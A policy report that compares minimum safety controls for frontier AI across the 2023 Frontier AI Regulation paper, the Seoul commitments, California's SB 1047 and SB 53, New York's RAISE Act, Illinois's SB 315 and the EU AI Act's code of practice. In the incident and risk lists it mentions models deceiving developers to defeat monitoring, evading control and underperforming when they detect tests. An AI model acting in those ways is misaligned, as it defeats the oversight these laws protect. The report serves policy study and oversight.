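# Minimum required controls for frontier AI: the main proposals and how they compare

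## What a minimum set of controls is

A minimum set of controls for frontier AI is the least that a law or proposal requires of every developer it covers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, and developers are covered based on the computing power they use, their revenue or their spending. A control is a duty that someone can check and enforce, such as a requirement to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons and publish the results before release, with a fine for failing to do so. A duty to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to count, because no inspector could establish that a company had failed to meet it. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have passed minimum sets, and the European Union has one in the AI Act and its code of practice.

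A small set of controls costs less to meet. Every duty takes staff and money, and a large company absorbs the expense more easily than a new one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a demanding state bill, says duties should be proportionate to the risk and fall on companies with the resources to comply. A short list also passes sooner. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. It found that the most demanding US state bills stalled, while modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practice became law.

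The science is also unsettled. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that premature rules could entrench poor methods, since tests for dangerous abilities were still crude. Safeguards are still uncertain too. According to CSIS's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards and that nobody knows how well many of them work in practice. The parties also want different things. Developers want room to decide for themselves, while some safety researchers want an authority that can block a release. They are most likely to agree on a short list.

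A "minimum" set of controls can mean the least that would keep the risk acceptable or the most that every party will agree to. CSIS uses the second meaning when it describes the most widely accepted measures as a "minimum common denominator". A set that every party agrees to may still leave the risk too high, and lists become easier to agree on partly by leaving out whatever someone objected to.

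### The basic controls

Most of the argument concerns four controls: evaluation, incident reporting, access restriction and audit.

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Testers might check whether it can break into computer networks, deceive the people who oversee it, or help a non-expert design a weapon. This lets the developer learn how the model fails before users do.

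Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong, usually within a fixed time. Airlines report near misses as well as crashes so that investigators can warn other airlines that fly the same aircraft. Laws differ considerably on which events a developer must report.

Access restriction limits who can obtain a model's weights, use the model or use its dangerous capabilities. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A pharmacy restricts access in a similar way when it leaves some medicines on the open shelf, requires a prescription for others and locks a few away.

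An audit is an examination by an outsider. A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and an adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass a compliance audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is complying, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had by then promised to commission compliance reviews.

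Other duties support these. A safety framework is the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, and it gives auditors a standard to check the developer against. A transparency report accompanies a model and describes its uses, limits, and risk assessments, including their results. Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing staff who take safety concerns to the authorities, who might otherwise never learn that a report was missing or false. Penalties give companies a reason to comply when compliance is expensive. They are usually fines, though Anderljung and colleagues point out that financial regulators also publish offenders' names and can ban them from a market.

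### Which models, and which uses

A law has to specify which models it covers, preferably before anyone has trained them. Most sets of controls do this with a threshold for training compute, which is a rough measure of a model's scale. Compute is counted in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Most US texts set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, while the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. The American figure was one of the options that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in July 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI used it a few months later, and most state bills have followed the order.

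A compute threshold is simple and objective, and a developer can work out in advance whether it will cross it. Because computing power is expensive, the companies that cross the threshold can generally afford to comply. But training methods improve, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year, and models just under the threshold become riskier. Someone could also take an openly published model from below the threshold and train it further until it crosses the threshold. When Newsom vetoed the California bill in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Two possible remedies are lowering the threshold over time by a formula and letting an authority name smaller models individually, as the EU does.

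Duties can apply to a model's release, its internal use or both. Release means making a model available outside the company, whether as a chatbot, through a paid connection to other firms' software or by publishing the weights. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, before release or without it. A duty that begins at release does not cover internal use, and Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons to think this is a mistake. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies first try models out on small groups and their own staff, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A developer might also keep a model in-house permanently and sell only what it produces. The United States already requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft, on the view that research flights carry risks of their own. But the same paper concedes that rules covering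 development can burden research, including safety research.

### The first list of standards, 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, provided much of the template for later proposals. Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim. Anderljung and colleagues started from three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, and its developer may not notice them. Second, users find ways around the safeguards on a released model. Third, models spread, as happened when Meta offered researchers access to the weights of LLaMA in February 2023 and people posted them on several websites within a week.

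"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposes three building blocks for a regulatory regime. First, experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would write safety standards together, possibly with government coordination. Second, registration and reporting requirements would let regulators see what developers were doing. Third, the standards would be enforced by a supervisory authority with power to fine or, at the strictest, by requiring a licence to deploy a model and perhaps to develop one. The paper supports licences only for the highest-risk activities and describes them as probably excessive for the models of 2023.

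The standards themselves, which the authors offered as a minimum, were these:

1. Assess each model's risks, testing for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, during training and immediately afterwards. A capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could already do without it.
2. Bring in outside experts to examine the model, with enough skill, access, money and time to do it properly. A shallow audit gives false assurance.
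3. Follow a standard protocol that ties the form of deployment to the assessed risk.
4. Keep watching after release. Repeat a light version of the assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and before any large update; set up channels for incident reports; and keep the ability to withdraw the model at short notice.

The third standard carries most of the weight, because it attaches a consequence to a test result. The paper sketched how the protocol might run:

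| Assessed risk | Rule for deployment | Example of a model |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Add no restrictions | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, for example for 12 months | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
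| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Verify customers' identity, limit further training by users, prohibit certain applications | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could predict pathogens that escape them |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot confidently reduce | Do not deploy; guard against theft; consider deleting the model | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

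Beyond the minimum, the authors listed practices they expected later standards to include: avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next, predicting a model's abilities before training it, using the best available alignment methods, setting up internal audit, and securing models against theft. They also cited a survey of 51 experts, in which 98 percent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before deployment. The same share agreed that developers should submit to outside audits and red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave). The sample is small, and the experts were judging what laboratories should do, which is different from what the law should require.

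The authors were unsure or divided on several points. Some would have preferred to define frontier AI by its novelty and breadth, because defining it by danger means judging how dangerous a system is before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. They worried that licences could concentrate power in the few companies that held them, and that regulators who depended on industry for expertise would end up serving it.

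### The Seoul commitments, 2024

Less than a year later, companies promised to do much of what was on the list. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes how the commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

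AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight commitments. Companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment; set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable; explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds; and set out what they would do if a model crossed one. In extreme cases, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to keep improving their methods, assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explain how outsiders were involved. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

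The eight commitments resemble the 2023 list in outline, but several parts are weaker. Each company would set its own thresholds, with outside input. Anderljung and colleagues wanted independent experts to examine every frontier model, whereas the signatories would consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved. The commitments include no duty to report incidents to an authority, and no regulator or penalty enforces them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them when they were announced and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

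In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from only 12 of the 20 signatories. Six had published none, including France's Mistral AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts 12 and reports that all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among those that had not met the commitment.

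In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frontier safety frameworks published by AI companies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they acknowledge may be natural in so young a field. More seriously, they found that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them. Much of what the companies published therefore doesn't meet the definition of a control as something that can be checked.

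The promise to hold back a dangerous model has fared worst. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the institute's grades, but it matters less for the pledges because anyone can compare their successive versions.

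### Three questions for every set

Two sets can contain the same four controls and still work quite differently, depending on who writes the standard, who checks it, and who can stop a model.

The standard may come from a legislature, a regulator, a technical body or the developer itself. A law that requires every company to publish and follow a safety framework leaves the framework's content to the company. The developer's own staff, an auditor the developer pays, or government examiners may do the checking, and they may check only whether the developer meets the standard or also whether the standard is adequate. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer wrote its own standard and decided how far anyone else could check it.

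The Seoul commitments also left each company to decide whether to hold back a model. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS considers this consistent with the commitments, but adds that no authority could have compelled it and that another company might have decided otherwise. On 12 June the US government did block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, but it used export controls, and the directive applied only to people who were not US citizens.

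## The state laws of California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 and then a thorough revision of it on 27 March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

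*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, traces the three laws to a single template. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. A company that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois also requires an outside audit. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom described California's law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

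Legislators in California and New York first passed stronger bills. The governors' objections to those bills explain much of what the current laws leave out.

### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in August 2024. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill and later wrote SB 53. SB 1047 defined a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model made by further training a covered model, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

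The duties would have started before training. A developer would have had to protect the model from theft, even by highly skilled and well-funded attackers. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under its control, but not of copies held by others. Finally, it would have had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it.

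The developer would then have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer would have been barred from releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training, testing and legal compliance.

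An independent auditor would have checked each company's compliance with the statute every year from 2026. Because the statute required reasonable care and banned unreasonable risk, the auditor would probably have had to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough. A senior executive would also have had to sign a yearly statement that included an estimate of the risk that a critical harm would occur even if the company followed its protocol.

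Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it ignored small, specialised models and that it applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked for rules with a firmer basis in evidence. His veto message appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the later bill. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out some of the recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

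### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 sorts companies into two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This total includes later rounds of training by the same developer, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

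Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), revenue alone determines whether a developer is in the upper tier. A young laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has little revenue therefore stays in the tier with lighter requirements, however capable its model is.

Nearly every duty refers to "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

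- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or committed an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law does not count harm that accumulates over many small incidents, a fall in share prices, the lawful activity of the federal government, or a risk from information that people could easily find without an AI model. The final law sets a lower threshold for the number of victims than an earlier draft, which in July 2025 required more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

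### The developer writes the standard

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. taking account of national and international standards and of best practice in the industry;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
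3. applying safeguards in the light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. revising the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
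9. organising its internal governance so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

The law does not set a threshold, name a test or define an acceptable level of risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and said that developers need only set out whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could satisfy the fifth item by disclosing that it uses no third parties.

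Once the framework exists, however, breaking it is illegal. Suppose a company's framework promises that two outside laboratories will test its safeguards against biological misuse before every release. If the company releases a model after only one has tested them, it has violated California law and the attorney general can sue. If it had promised only to consult outside experts where appropriate, the same release would probably have been lawful.

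The company can also change the framework without anyone's approval, and the statute does not limit how far a revision may lower the standard. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. That period seems to start when the change is made, so a company might release a model under a weaker framework before the public has seen the new text.

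This arrangement gives company promises a legal force that the Seoul commitments lacked. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove any statement precise enough that the company could be found to have broken it. Stelling and colleagues found the published frameworks vague even before vagueness offered a legal advantage. SB 1047 would have required wording that an outsider could check, but SB 53 does not.

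Supporters of SB 53 rely on disclosure instead. The committee's analysis repeats a comparison from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* between AI developers and the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers also know more about their models than outsiders do. Lawmakers who do not yet know what a good safety test looks like can still require companies to disclose which tests they ran, then use that information to write better rules. How well this works depends on how much the companies disclose, and SB 53 leaves much of that decision to them.

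### What developers must disclose and report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A company in the lower tier must give only its website, a means of contacting it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It does not have to describe how the model could be misused. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework.

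The report is due before or at release, so outsiders may have no time to study it before the model is in use. Developers may put the information in a system card, the technical document that commonly accompanies a new model. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have entitled the attorney general to see the full text of a safety protocol on request.

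Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and notify the office. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but the legislature removed that provision in the final weeks. The requirement is still unusual because it regularly gives a public authority information about models that a company has not released.

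The incident duty applies to both tiers. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too. These events qualify:

- someone obtains, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
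- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

All but the last of these require harm to have already occurred. If a thief copies a model's weights and simply keeps them, the theft is not a reportable incident, although the state might want to know about it while it could still act. SB 1047, by contrast, counted any theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The committee's analysis lists the requirement of actual harm among the amendments that responded to the bill's opponents.

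### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. The company may not use a contract to stop them from reporting, or punish them for it.

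If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues and can make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter. Earlier drafts protected contractors, but the final text does not. It also leaves out engineers whose jobs are unrelated to safety incidents, and they must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

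The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, this is 0.2 percent of a year's sales, and for the biggest developers it is far less. The profits from an early release would often exceed the fine, though a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise would also hurt the company in other ways.

The penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the statute sets no fine if they don't. Their employees can still sue over retaliation.

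From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including the compute and revenue thresholds. Any change would require new legislation.

### What Wiener gave up

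| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary use at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; a large developer describes how it decides |
| Shutdown | Capability required before training begins | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
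| Companies that rent out computing power | Identify customers who could train a covered model; be able to cut them off | No requirement |
| Changes to the thresholds | A state agency, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models | Recommendations to the legislature |
| Maximum fine | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
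| Court orders against a developer | Available to the attorney general | Only in whistleblower cases |

Under SB 1047, the fine for a first harmful violation could have reached $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. SB 53 also started with a maximum fine of $10 million, and Wiener made his concessions in stages. When the Assembly committee first approved SB 53, by ten votes to none, the bill still required independent audits from 2030. Later amendments removed the audits and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. Over the same period, the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the bill lost a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which companies it covered.

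The vote suggests that audits were not the obstacle to a majority in that committee. The analysis attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns. It lists the opponents as of September 2025: the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which were against the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another industry association, which wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported the bill. The newest amendments were only days old, so some of these groups may not have had time to reconsider.

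### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. If a company used a frontier model to train a cheaper one to match its abilities, a technique known as distillation, the cheaper model also counted as a frontier model once its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. This addressed part of Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models.

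Its central rule barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and compliance with the law. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

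The attorney general would have had legal grounds to stop a release before anyone was hurt, but would have needed to learn of the danger, go to court and persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable. No one would have had to approve a model in advance.

Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature would change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her criticism has some merit, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk, and a developer could not have known in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. The legislature repealed the whole text and replaced it with one that follows California's and omits the ban, rather than making the standard clearer.

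The amended act, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S. 8828, uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party. The amendments also removed the clause on distilled models and replaced spending on compute with revenue as the test for the heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's comparison, calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's. The ten headings are the same, but New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the demand for detail as an advance, though the difference in wording will matter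 only if it is enforced.

New York has created an office to do that within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office and fund it through fees, and penalties can reach $3 million. The office can also issue rules, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. This may prove the most important difference between the two states, because New York's office can respond to new evidence itself, within the limits of the statute, while California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature. Starting in January 2028, the New York office must also publish a yearly report that includes any changes to the law it recommends.

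New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or, if earlier, when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The legislature kept the 72-hour deadline from the 2025 bill but dropped that bill's wider definition of an incident, which covered stolen weights, failures of important controls and a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's narrower list instead.

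California and New York also differ on internal use. A New York developer needs the office's agreement to send its risk summaries less often than every three months, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies. New York also offers whistleblowers less than California does, since neither the 2025 bill nor the amended act contains a section protecting them.

### Illinois and the annual audit

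Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Under SB 315, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such mandate for large AI developers in the United States. The audits begin in 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect.

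The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, from the local radio station Rewind 93.5, reports that late amendments clarified what qualifications the auditor must have, what an audit should include and how the auditor must protect proprietary information. The amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. Anthropic thus helped to shape the terms of audits it would itself face, although a developer does know better than most people what an auditor would need to see.

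The Illinois law is best read as requiring an audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether that framework is adequate. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it an audit of compliance, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* specifies compliance with the developer's own framework. *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, a guide from the small firm MS Law Group, describes a broader audit that also examines whether the company's internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. "Material gaps" could be read as inviting the auditor to judge the framework itself.

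MS Law Group also compares these audits to financial audits, but an accountant checks a company's books against rules the company did not write, while an auditor in Illinois will check an AI developer against a framework that the developer wrote and can revise. If the developer commits in its framework to a particular test before each release, the auditor can ask for the results and report that they are missing. If it commits to "appropriate safeguards", the auditor will struggle to find a breach. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked developers against duties set out in the statute itself.

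Even a narrow audit gives outsiders another way to learn whether a developer follows its framework. In California and New York, they mostly rely on the developer for this information, unless an employee speaks up or the state investigates. An Illinois auditor will have a right of access, because the act sets requirements for access, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). The act also sets requirements for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. According to MS Law Group, the public will see a summary and regulators will receive a redacted version of the report. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted report.

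California took up outside checking again in September 2026 with the final texts of SB 813, which concerns verifiers, and AB 1405, which concerns auditors.

Most of SB 315's other duties resemble those already described. Its transparency report must cover the same contents as California's, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their contacts and places of business, and must pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement is due by 1 January 2027, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. Developers must report incidents to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or to the police or another safety authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines are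 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek them, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. Illinois also sets more requirements for companies' internal whistleblower channels and, like California, stops cities and counties from writing their own rules.

All three states have planned for possible federal regulation. California and New York allow a developer to report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, if the state has designated that rule as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois applies this approach to much more of its law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's emergency management agency must designate equivalent or stricter federal requirements for incident reporting, for reducing catastrophic risk and for independent audits. A developer that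 met a strong enough federal law could satisfy much of SB 315 without separate work for Illinois. Congress could also preempt the state laws altogether, and a federal replacement would not have to be as strict.

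## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many kinds of AI, and one chapter covers general-purpose models. That chapter's heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly those that US laws call frontier models. The Act states these duties in four short clauses, and the 40-page safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice sets out a way to meet them. A developer that follows the code must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and must hold a model back if the risk turns out to be higher. The laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no such rule.

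### Which models the Act covers

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official page with the text as amended to July 2026, lists two ways a model can count as posing systemic risk under the Act. First, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Second, the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This second route could cover a small but dangerous model of the kind Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047. The Commission can also change the compute threshold as training methods improve, a power that no agency in California has.

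The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one and does not depend on revenue. A developer in California's lighter tier could therefore be subject to every duty in Europe, with some simplified paperwork if it is small. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a developer can challenge the presumption by arguing to the European Commission that its model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that adapts someone else's model does not automatically take on all the original developer's duties.

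Article 55, the text of which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, then requires the developer to do four things:

1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities "without undue delay", along with possible remedies;
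4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Words like "adequate" and "undue" leave much open to interpretation. The Act also defines systemic risk more loosely than the US laws define catastrophic risk. Its definition covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

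### The code of practice

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code that would fill in the Act's details, and published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, Safety and Security, is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. Bengio was one of the third chapter's three chairs, and Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of its six vice-chairs. The chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) contains ten commitments, each divided into measures.

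Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 bind every developer whose model qualifies. The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though the code itself states that following it is not conclusive proof. European technical standards, once they exist, will carry more legal weight, because a developer that meets them will be presumed to comply with the duties they cover.

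### From framework to model report

The developer first writes a safety framework, which sets out who is responsible for managing systemic risks and how the developer will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The framework must also include a forecast of when the developer will have a model more dangerous than any it has built. The developer must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the criteria. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. At least once a year after release, the developer must reassess whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is good enough.

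Next the developer identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks, drawing on a list of examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios describing how the harm might happen.

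The developer then analyses each risk by combining general research, tests of the model, and a step-by-step account of how the harm could occur. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming because it detects a test. Where appropriate, they need access to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks. Finally, the developer estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. It may express this as a range of percentages and euros or as a word such as "moderate", so estimates from different companies are hard to compare.

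The developer compares these findings with the acceptance criteria in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must use measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguard failures.

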